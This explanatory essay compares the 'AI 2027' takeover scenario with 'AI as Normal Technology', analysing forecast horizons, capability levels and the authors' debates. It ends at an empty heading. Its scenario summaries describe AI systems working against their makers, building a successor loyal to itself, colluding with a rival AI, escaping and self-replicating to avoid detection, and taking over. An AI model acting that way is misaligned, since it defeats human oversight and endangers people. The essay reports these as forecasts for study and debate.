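# Time Horizons and Capability Levels in the Dispute between AI as Normal Technology and AI Takeover Forecasts

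## The two forecasts and how claims can differ in scope

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society range from slow economic change to the loss of human control over the future. Two of the most widely read were published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a dated scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, surpass human ability within months and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts large effects that take decades to arrive while people remain in control. The two forecasts often concern different years and different kinds of AI system, so it takes some care to identify where they contradict each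 other, although readers have mostly treated them as opposites.

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the forecast with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and competitive forecaster Eli Lifland. Their central prediction is that superhuman AI will change the world more over the coming decade than the Industrial Revolution did. To make that concrete, they used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write a scenario that moves forward a few months at a time.

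In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain sets its AI systems to work on AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. Kokotajlo and colleagues track it with a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI help speeds up the discovery of better training methods. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 10 in June 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year of such progress every month. By September 2027 it is about 50. OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than the best human in March 2027, and one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task in December 2027. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when researchers suspect the newest system of working against them. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The system builds a successor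 loyal to itself, governments come to trust that successor, and in 2030 AI systems that nobody can overrule release biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. They predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades and that people and organisations will be in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. This prediction, the part of their thesis that can conflict with *AI 2027*, is the *normal-technology view*. They count electricity as a normal technology and expect AI to change society in a similar way, so a "normal" technology can still have major effects.

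They expect slow change because a new ability must go through several stages before it has its effects. After a method such as the large language model is invented, companies build products on it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change around them. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use, including those changes in work, organisations and law. Making a product available to millions of people is only a step towards diffusion. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reported that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

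*AI as Normal Technology* argues that recursive self-improvement would not change its forecast much, because many of the limits on what AI can achieve are *external bottlenecks*, which lie outside the AI system. Examples are the time a clinical trial takes, regulation and missing real-world data. A better-designed model does not remove these limits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, disputes this. It argues that the adopters who matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by government and the military, and that little prevents an AI company from using its own models at once. It expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years of 2025.

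A *takeover scenario* is an account in which AI systems beyond human ability end up controlling the future against human wishes. Of the two endings of *AI 2027*, only the race ending is a takeover scenario. The slowdown ending covers the same years and includes the same explosive growth in ability, so even within *AI 2027*, rapid progress does not have to end in loss of control.

### Outcome, years and capability level

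A forecast has three parts: an outcome, a span of years, and the level of ability the AI systems have reached. In conversation, people routinely leave out one or two. "AI will stay under human control" gives only an outcome, so nobody could say what would count against it by 2040.

The span of years that a claim covers is its *horizon*. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. The two have nothing to do with each other beyond the name.)

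The *capability level* is how able the AI systems are, ranging from today's tools to systems far beyond any human. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by members of the *AI 2027* team, forecasts separate dates for several levels within this range. One is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A higher level is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast for the automated coder is not a forecast for this higher level, and still less for anything above it.

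Two further levels matter throughout the dispute. The two author teams jointly defined the lower one, *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence), in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025. It is AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans. They noted that other writers use "superintelligence", or plain "AGI", for roughly the same thing. As a result, two people using the same term can be arguing about systems that are years apart.

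*Superintelligence*, in the stricter sense, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea is coherent. They argue that humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people extend with their tools. The AI Futures Project replied that it may be hopeless to rank Mozart against Einstein, but it is easy to rank Mozart against a tree shrew. That seems right, since a vague concept can still apply clearly in extreme cases, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build a machine that extreme.

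A claim's *scope* is its time horizon and capability level. Two forecasts contradict each other only where their scopes overlap and they make incompatible predictions about the same outcome. Suppose one person believes that AI systems like those of 2025 will not escape human control before 2035, and another believes that superintelligence, whenever it comes, will probably take over. Both can be right, but they start to disagree if the first adds that no system, however capable, will escape control before 2035, and the second adds that superintelligence will come by 2030. In a *matched comparison*, both sides forecast the same outcome for the same years and capability level.

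Every added detail in *AI 2027*, down to the committee's 6–4 vote, makes the story as a whole less likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but that a detailed one gives people something definite to examine even if that particular version is improbable. A fair comparison with the normal-technology view should therefore use a broader claim that the story illustrates, such as "superintelligence will exist by 2035".

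### Splitting a takeover forecast into two factors

For takeover in particular, a little probability theory helps. By the definition above, a takeover requires AI beyond human ability, so it cannot have happened by year T unless such AI exists by year T. It follows that

P(takeover by year T) = P(superhuman AI by T) × P(takeover by T, given such AI).

Call the first term on the right the arrival factor and the second the danger factor. (Someone who thinks that weaker systems could also take over would have to add another term for that case.)

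Here is an example with three hypothetical forecasters. A expects superhuman AI soon and thinks it would be dangerous. B thinks it would be just as dangerous but expects it much later. C expects it as soon as A does but thinks people would almost certainly keep it under control.

| Forecaster | Danger factor | Arrival by 2035 | Takeover by 2035 | Arrival by 2100 | Takeover by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
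| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

B and C both put the probability of takeover by 2035 below 1%, against A's 18%, so a journalist who looked only at that date would call both sceptics. But B's probability of takeover by 2100 is 21%, which is close to A's 28.5% and about twenty-two times C's. A's probability is thirty times C's at both dates.

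The ratio between two people's takeover forecasts is the ratio of their arrival factors times the ratio of their danger factors. For 2035, that is 20 × 1 for A and B, and 1 × 30 for A and C. As the horizon lengthens, the arrival factors of people who expect superhuman AI to arrive eventually all get close to 1, because no probability can exceed 1, and so their ratio shrinks towards 1. A longer horizon gives no similar reason for the ratio of danger factors to shrink. Comparing forecasts for a later year therefore tests whether a dispute is about dates, in which case it fades, or about what superhuman AI would do, in which case it persists.

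A gap that remains in 2100 can come from disagreement about whether superhuman AI will arrive or about how it would behave, so one has to check which factor causes it. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, agrees with B about 2035 but thinks superhuman AI is very probably impossible, so that the arrival factor is still 0.03 in 2100. D's takeover forecast stays at 0.009, about as far from A's as C's is, but the gap has nothing to do with how such AI would behave. This matters for the real dispute because Narayanan and Kapoor hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

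The capability level has to stay fixed too. Suppose that A also gives strong AGI a probability of 0.8 by 2035, and that superintelligence comes only after strong AGI. A's takeover forecast is still 0.18, but it is now split into 0.8 × 0.225 instead of 0.6 × 0.3. Two people with identical views could each use a different capability level and wrongly conclude that they disagree about both arrival and danger.

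Some real readers hold a position like B's. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their case for slow economic effects and their case for safety rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, many readers find the framework useful for thinking about the economy but remain unconvinced about safety.

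*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation in which Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, disagreed about the two factors separately. Their main disagreement was over the chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of gains in ability) produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They also disagreed about how well such AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Their probability estimates concern the arrival factor and would converge over a longer horizon. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that is a rough stand-in for the arrival of AI beyond every expert, their estimates for 2040 can differ by at most a factor of two, compared with more than 2.5 before 2029. A longer horizon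 would not narrow their disagreement about how the AI would treat people.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these numerical probabilities. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes and disputes, they argue that AI risk has no class of similar past events and no precise model from which to calculate, so every estimate is a personal judgement. Even if they are right, the formula is useful, mainly for identifying which factor a person thinks is small. Somebody who refuses to give a number can still say whether takeover is unlikely because superhuman AI will not come or because people would control it if it did. The formula cannot supply an answer that a side has declined to give, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world beyond a certain point. Their silence about the far future implies neither a probability near zero nor agreement with A.

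The example simplifies by holding each danger factor constant. The danger factor may depend on when superhuman AI arrives, for instance because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. Suppose B thinks the extra decades would cut the danger factor from 0.3 to 0.1. B's forecast for 2100 is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, about a quarter of A's. The forecasts for 2100 still differ, even though A and B would agree on how dangerous superhuman AI would be if it arrived in 2035.

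## What each side's texts say about dates and capability

Neither side states the years and the capability level of its forecast in one place. Readers have to piece them together from the original texts, later explanations and, for *AI 2027*, a series of revised dates. Narayanan and Kapoor claim more about the far future than many readers assume, and *AI 2027* was less committed to the year 2027 than its title suggests.

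### How far ahead the normal-technology view looks

Only the prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's three-part thesis has a timescale. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives it as decades, with no end year. Their undated prescription is that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Part I of the essay argues that the effects will be slow, and Part II describes the resulting world, in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI will stop improving at that point. They write "We do not know" about what comes next, and compare themselves to someone trying to foresee computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in ability.

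"AI as Normal Technology" gives no year for the world described in its Part II, so it is hard to say when its forecast runs out. The AI Futures Project tried to get Narayanan and Kapoor to name a date by which transformative AI would have some stated probability, but they did not give one. Its writers then guessed from the Industrial Revolution comparison that the unknown period starts 50 to 100 years from now, while admitting that the two might have 25 or 200 years in mind.

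Narayanan and Kapoor give their own account of the same exchange. They tell the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario, because they think writing one makes sense only to someone who already holds the rival worldview. They add that human choices could still bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction. That makes the thesis harder to evaluate, because if things went badly, a defender could say that people had ignored the prescription instead of conceding that the prediction was wrong.

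"AI as Normal Technology" presents its picture as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. A median requires ordering the possible futures, and the natural order here is by how soon transformative effects arrive. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor's median were 2055 (they name no such year). They would then put the probability of transformative effects by 2055 at 0.5, but their probability for 2035 could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Someone who puts it at 0.01 and someone who puts it at 0.45 could both have this same median. The essay's claim about the median therefore conflicts with the view of anyone whose own median is much earlier, but it is compatible with a substantial chance of fast change. Any sharper disagreement between the two sides would have to come from other things Narayanan and Kapoor have written.

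### Whether the view covers only present methods

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim covers more than generative AI. People often reconcile their forecast with *AI 2027* by supposing that the pair are writing about language models and similar tools, and that *AI 2027* is about a different kind of system that comes later. The label "normal technology" encourages this reading. A reviewer for the legal-scholarship site Jotwell expected the label to cause misinterpretation, and imagined readers asking how anyone could call generative AI "normal". In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant had taken the phrase to mean things like smartphones, apps and autocorrect. After another user replied, the participant concluded that Narayanan expects a gradual path to something much like AGI, able for example to run a whole company without human input.

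In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis is not specific to large language models or to any other kind of AI. They point out that the title is "AI as normal technology" and not "AI as *a* normal technology", because they mean everything that people call AI, along with similar technologies that go by other names. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count a weak model as evidence for the thesis or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They were therefore puzzled when interest in the essay surged after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many users.

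The guide also explicitly extends the thesis to recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns if it happened. In a passage of the essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument for slow impact applies even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up".

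Narayanan and Kapoor qualify this in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with expecting the thesis to hold even then, but it means that their confidence falls as the capability level rises. That may not have seemed urgent when they wrote the guide, since they thought the AI community was nowhere close to self-improvement.

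*AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. It therefore doesn't address the military's role in *AI 2027* as one of the key adopters.

In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or stopped being useful. Their forecast must therefore cover strong AGI, or its early arrival could not count against them. If strong AGI comes more slowly, they think nobody can reasonably foresee the endpoint, although their framework could remain helpful along the way.

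### Claims without an end date

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims have no time frame, and the most concrete of these are about forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because both tasks have a high "irreducible error." Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, for example, and they believe that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. In chess, by contrast, computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage.

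Narayanan generalised the point in slides for a World Bank conference, where he distinguished three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He asks in the slide's title whether superintelligence will change the equation, and answers that "most tasks aren't like chess". This argument is about the nature of the tasks, so if it holds for the AI of 2030, it should also hold for the AI of 2080.

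In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that human forecasting can improve. Better polling improves forecasts, and AI-assisted research might improve the training of human forecasters. They count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so progress in AI can raise both human and AI performance. This makes the prediction harder to test. If a team of forecasters consults an AI and does only as well as that AI does alone, the AI has not outperformed the humans, so the prediction still holds even if the humans contributed nothing. A fair test has to specify in advance which tools the humans may use, and the essay's phrase "simple automated tools" is the best guide to what Narayanan and Kapoor originally meant.

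In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as wrong or soon to be proved wrong. The critic thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers that the wrong question. The critic would rather ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and answers yes, rejecting the normal-technology view on this larger question without setting a deadline.

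Other claims reach just as far:

- In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI systems. That takes the claim to about 2075.
- The essay describes the training of models to refuse harmful requests as extremely brittle, and the weakness as inherent and unlikely to be fixable.
- In the guide, they consider it not particularly hard to control AI without first aligning it (that is, without first giving it the right goals), and they think this needs no scientific breakthrough.
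- They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

This list is hard to reconcile with "We do not know". If superintelligence is impossible, it will still be impossible in 2100, so Narayanan and Kapoor do know something about the world that follows Part II. Apart from the claim about jobs, neither the claims nor the reasons for them are limited to the foreseeable decades, so it is more natural to read Narayanan and Kapoor as declining to describe the later world while still ruling certain things out of it. Their agnosticism about the far future is therefore only partial, and anyone who relies on it to show that the two sides do not conflict has to account for these claims.

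### The dates in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues put a date on nearly everything, but it is hard to tell how confident they are in each date. The scenario's main steps in capability are as follows.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI systems can do |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents carry out small errands on a computer, unreliably |
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster |
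| Late 2026 | AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments, and triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| March 2027 | AI codes better than the best human |
| September 2027 | Algorithmic progress runs at about 50 times the human pace |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

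OpenBrain's safety team also finds that the January 2027 system, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Nobody knows how well it would do this over the following weeks, or whether it would try.

The December step comes after the story splits in October 2027, but AI goes on to surpass every human in both endings. The authors finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. In the race ending, China and the United States each try to use a misaligned AI (one whose real goals differ from those its makers intended) as a defence against the other. In 2029 the two AIs make a deal with each other instead, and the takeover follows in 2030.

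Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research enough to change those trends, and the scenario describes this part as much less predictable. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 presents that pace as roughly a median guess and treats a pace up to about five times faster or slower as plausible. The one-year step could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. If it started on schedule and went at the slow end of that range, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031.

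When the scenario came out, 2027 was its authors' mode for the arrival of AGI, meaning the single most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note they added to the website in November 2025. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and smaller amounts to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%.

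Asterisk gives the forecasters' actual medians for strong AGI. When *AI 2027* came out, they were 2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland and 2031 for Larsen. By November 2025 they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

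Then the dates began to move closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August shortened the forecasts slightly more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a big change on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because of a new estimate by METR of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

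These figures concern different capability levels, so they don't form a single series. The 2025 medians are for strong AGI, the April 2026 median is for an automated coder, and the headline forecast of November 2026 is for an AI researcher. In the latest update, the closest milestone to strong AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI", the team's term for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone at 65% now has a median of 2027 or earlier, and anyone at 35% has a median of 2028 or later. Even 35% is a large change for Lifland, whose median a year earlier was 2035.

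News reports have added to the confusion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several articles as containing substantial errors. One, in *The Guardian*, had a headline about an expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The dates the team revises are for what AI can do, while the destruction happens later, in one of AI 2027's two endings.

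Lifland's median moved by four years in seven months, and then the whole team's forecasts swung back, so none of these dates is very reliable to within a few years. The swings matter less for the comparison with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect decades of gradual change, because no revision so far has come near to closing the gap between the two sides. The medians for strong AGI stayed between 2028 and 2035 throughout 2025, and the latest update gives an earlier date for the nearest equivalent milestone.

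### A prediction with a condition and no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, do not commit to a year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Their central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. In a statement quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), MIRI similarly predicts, without giving a date, that a *misaligned* superintelligence will be motivated and able to disempower and wipe out humanity.

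In the earlier formula, Yudkowsky and Soares put the danger factor close to 1 and leave the arrival factor open. Their claim applies equally to a superintelligence built in 2028 or 2090, as long as the methods and understanding behind it still resemble today's. Some readers wrongly attribute this restriction to present methods to Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the other side of the debate. The scope of the restriction is unclear because "remotely like" is vague. The claim surely covers the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, which grows out of language models within about a year, during an arms race. It might not cover a system that researchers built decades later, using a mature science of how such systems form their goals.

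Taken strictly, the book's central claim, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," does not contradict the normal-technology view. The claim can be true even if nobody can build superintelligence, so a person could accept it and also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence is impossible. The two sides conflict because MIRI treats superintelligence as a real prospect. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, MIRI favors halting AI development or regulating it strictly before it becomes unmanageable. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

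Yudkowsky and Soares's book contradicts the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, people build superintelligence within a few years of 2025, using methods that descend directly from current ones, and they survive and stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider that outcome plausible enough to write out in full, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to call it close to impossible.

### Where the claims meet

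The two sides disagree most directly about capability in forecasting and persuasion, the two tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor chose themselves. An AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task is, by definition, much better at both. Such a system would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction whether it appeared in December 2027 or in any other year, so changing the time horizon would not reconcile the two claims.

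Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about jobs conflicts with the latest forecast from the *AI 2027* team. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs until about 2075. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both could be right if "many jobs" means work such as plumbing and nursing. But Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have office work in mind too, since their claim in the Asterisk statement comes straight after a remark about replacing software engineers.

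Narayanan and Kapoor's answer about 2027 and the November 2026 forecast could both come true. An AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher running on its servers while shops, schools and most offices carry on much as they did in 2025. The two sides would then disagree about what happens next.

The table sets out the claims by capability level and period. Yudkowsky and Soares appear only in the bottom row, because their central claim is about superintelligence alone.

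| Capability level | To 2029 | The 2030s | Mid-century and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below strong AGI | Narayanan and Kapoor: gradual effects, with people in control. *AI 2027*: AI takes some jobs and speeds up AI research. Largely compatible. | Narayanan and Kapoor: effects still spreading. *AI 2027*: silent, because its AI passed this level in 2027. | Narayanan and Kapoor: more and more work consists of controlling AI, with no year given. *AI 2027*: silent. |
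| Strong AGI | Narayanan and Kapoor: do not expect it. *AI 2027*: arrives in 2027, though the authors' medians were later. Collision over arrival. | Narayanan and Kapoor: deployment by about 2035 would mean that their view had failed. *AI 2027* authors: medians of 2030 to 2035 in November 2025, since shortened. Collision over arrival. | Narayanan and Kapoor: humans are still better at many jobs until about 2075; silent on the world after a gradual arrival. *AI 2027*: silent, but its authors' medians put arrival well before this. Collision over jobs. |
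| Superintelligence | Narayanan and Kapoor: incoherent or impossible. *AI 2027*: arrives in December 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares: kills everyone if its makers use methods like today's. Collision over whether it can exist. | Narayanan and Kapoor: same denial. *AI 2027*: takeover in 2030, or humans stay in control. Yudkowsky and Soares: same condition. Collision over whether it can exist, and between Yudkowsky and Soares and the slowdown ending over survival. | Narayanan and Kapoor: same denial, but no description of the later world. *AI 2027*: silent. Yudkowsky and Soares: same condition, which no longer applies if methods and understanding have changed enough. Collision over whether it can exist. |

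## What the authors found when they compared predictions

People from both sides have also questioned one another directly. They debated in public in spring 2025, met at a workshop in July and published a joint statement in November. Each side could ask the other for dates and definitions missing from the texts, and several times the answers changed what the two sides seemed to disagree about.

### The debates of 2025

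Kokotajlo and Narayanan had talked before either forecast came out. In November 2024, Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* brought them together to look for common ground. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo conceded in one of their podcast conversations that, although the technological predictions in his 2021 forecast of 2026 had turned out very accurate, those about social effects had mostly pointed the wrong way. One forecaster's record proves little, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society.

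The first exchange of 2025, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, was between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, who did not co-write *AI 2027*, was then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She questioned Narayanan's claim that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI development. He argued that an AI system that drives cars or books travel has to learn from its failures in real conditions. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned in games, code and simulations carried over to messier work. Ten million practice runs on video games might then cut the real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against the speed limit, but he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make AI agents reliable.

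Cotra thought they disagreed most about how quickly the risks might emerge and how little warning there might be. Narayanan also called slow takeoff core to his thinking. Cotra noticed, too, that they were considering different outcomes. Narayanan was thinking about when AI would reach the most cautious users, such as hospitals and law firms, while Cotra was thinking about where the first explosive consequences would appear. Both could be right even if the two events happen decades apart.

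Cotra proposed several concrete observations, and Narayanan agreed that each would shift his views, which makes the normal-technology view easier to test. One was a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Another was an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A third was evidence that AI companies were letting their systems make procurement decisions and move large sums of money.

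On 6 May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, hosted a debate between Lifland and Kapoor. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary written shortly afterwards, the two agreed that AGI would not come overnight, and Lifland granted that Kapoor's forecast was plausible, though less likely than continued rapid progress. They argued most about human work. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI systems and checking their output. Lifland expected that role to last only for a short transition, until AI became better at monitoring than people. Kapoor's answer assumes that AI remains unable to do the checking itself, so they disagree partly about when it will be able to.

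Kokotajlo and Narayanan met again in June, in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). Kokotajlo asked for a rival scenario. Narayanan said the world in 2027 would look more or less like it did in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI improves rapidly inside AI companies during 2027 and starts to transform the economy only in 2028.

About half an hour in, one of the hosts complained that he still could not tell where Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed. Kokotajlo suggested they disagreed on two points: Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon, and he thought that even if it came, it would not transform the economy that fast. Narayanan agreed and added that he doubted superintelligence, on some definitions, would ever exist.

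To get around that doubt, Kokotajlo defined superintelligence modestly, as AI at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage should lead to a dramatic acceleration. Kokotajlo answered that the best performers are often far ahead of ordinary professionals. He thought SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing, and saw no reason for the limit to lie just above the best humans so far. With superintelligence in charge, he expected a fully automated economy in about one year instead of 20. Narayanan replied that one surgeon may be much faster than another, but a hospital has so many other bottlenecks that the surgeon's speed makes little difference overall. So they still had their second disagreement when they assumed the same capability level.

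Kokotajlo later asked Narayanan to suppose that very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan said he would then have been massively wrong about the timing, and that if research on controlling AI had not accelerated too, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. Both therefore think the danger factor (the chance of takeover once superhuman AI exists) is lower if such AI comes later. Neither gave a number, so their estimates for any particular arrival year could still differ widely.

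The rest of the debate suggests that they are, mostly because Kokotajlo and Narayanan expect different politics. Kokotajlo predicted that once AI companies had superintelligence, they would persuade the government to remove restrictions by warning that China would otherwise win. Narayanan expected the public to resist, and expected liability to make the organisations that use AI careful. His example was Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave out wrong information. That case shows that courts can make a company pay for a small mistake, but not how a government would act if it believed it was in an arms race, which is the situation Kokotajlo was describing.

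### The search for near-term disagreements

The joint statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-door meeting of a day and a half about automating AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, attended. They recalled in Asterisk that they spent two days looking for strongly held near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none.

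A month earlier, though, the Bankless hosts had easily found a disagreement by asking about 2030. Kokotajlo expected the world to be "utterly radically transformed" by then, probably with mines and factories that could keep growing without human workers. Narayanan expected no large-scale replacement of jobs. The difference seems to arise because "near-term" at the workshop meant the next few years, and 2030 is just beyond them. Kokotajlo also wasn't at the workshop, and Larsen, who was, expected strong AGI some years later than Kokotajlo did at the time.

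Toner and colleagues add a deeper reason. Participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automated research would develop:

- AI takes over a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to a factor of 10, 100 and then 1,000.
- AI takes over a growing share, but the extra results are too small to keep the loop going, and progress levels off.
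- Some activities resist automation, and they hold back the whole process however fast the rest becomes.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do.

The third picture follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much a system speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI does a share p of the research work instantly and humans do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating a fifth of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast, and automating half makes it twice as fast. If a tenth of the work can never be automated, research can never run more than 10 times as fast, but if p can reach 1, there is no such limit. People who disagree about that last tenth can therefore give the same forecast for the next two years, when p is still small, so their near-term agreement is weak evidence that their views will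 stay close.

Toner and colleagues found that each camp can explain away results that seem to favour the other, so new evidence may not settle the dispute. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, those expecting fast progress see acceleration, while those expecting slow progress may think that the easily specified tasks are being automated first. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should start now, but they differed widely on how likely it is.

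### What the two teams agreed on

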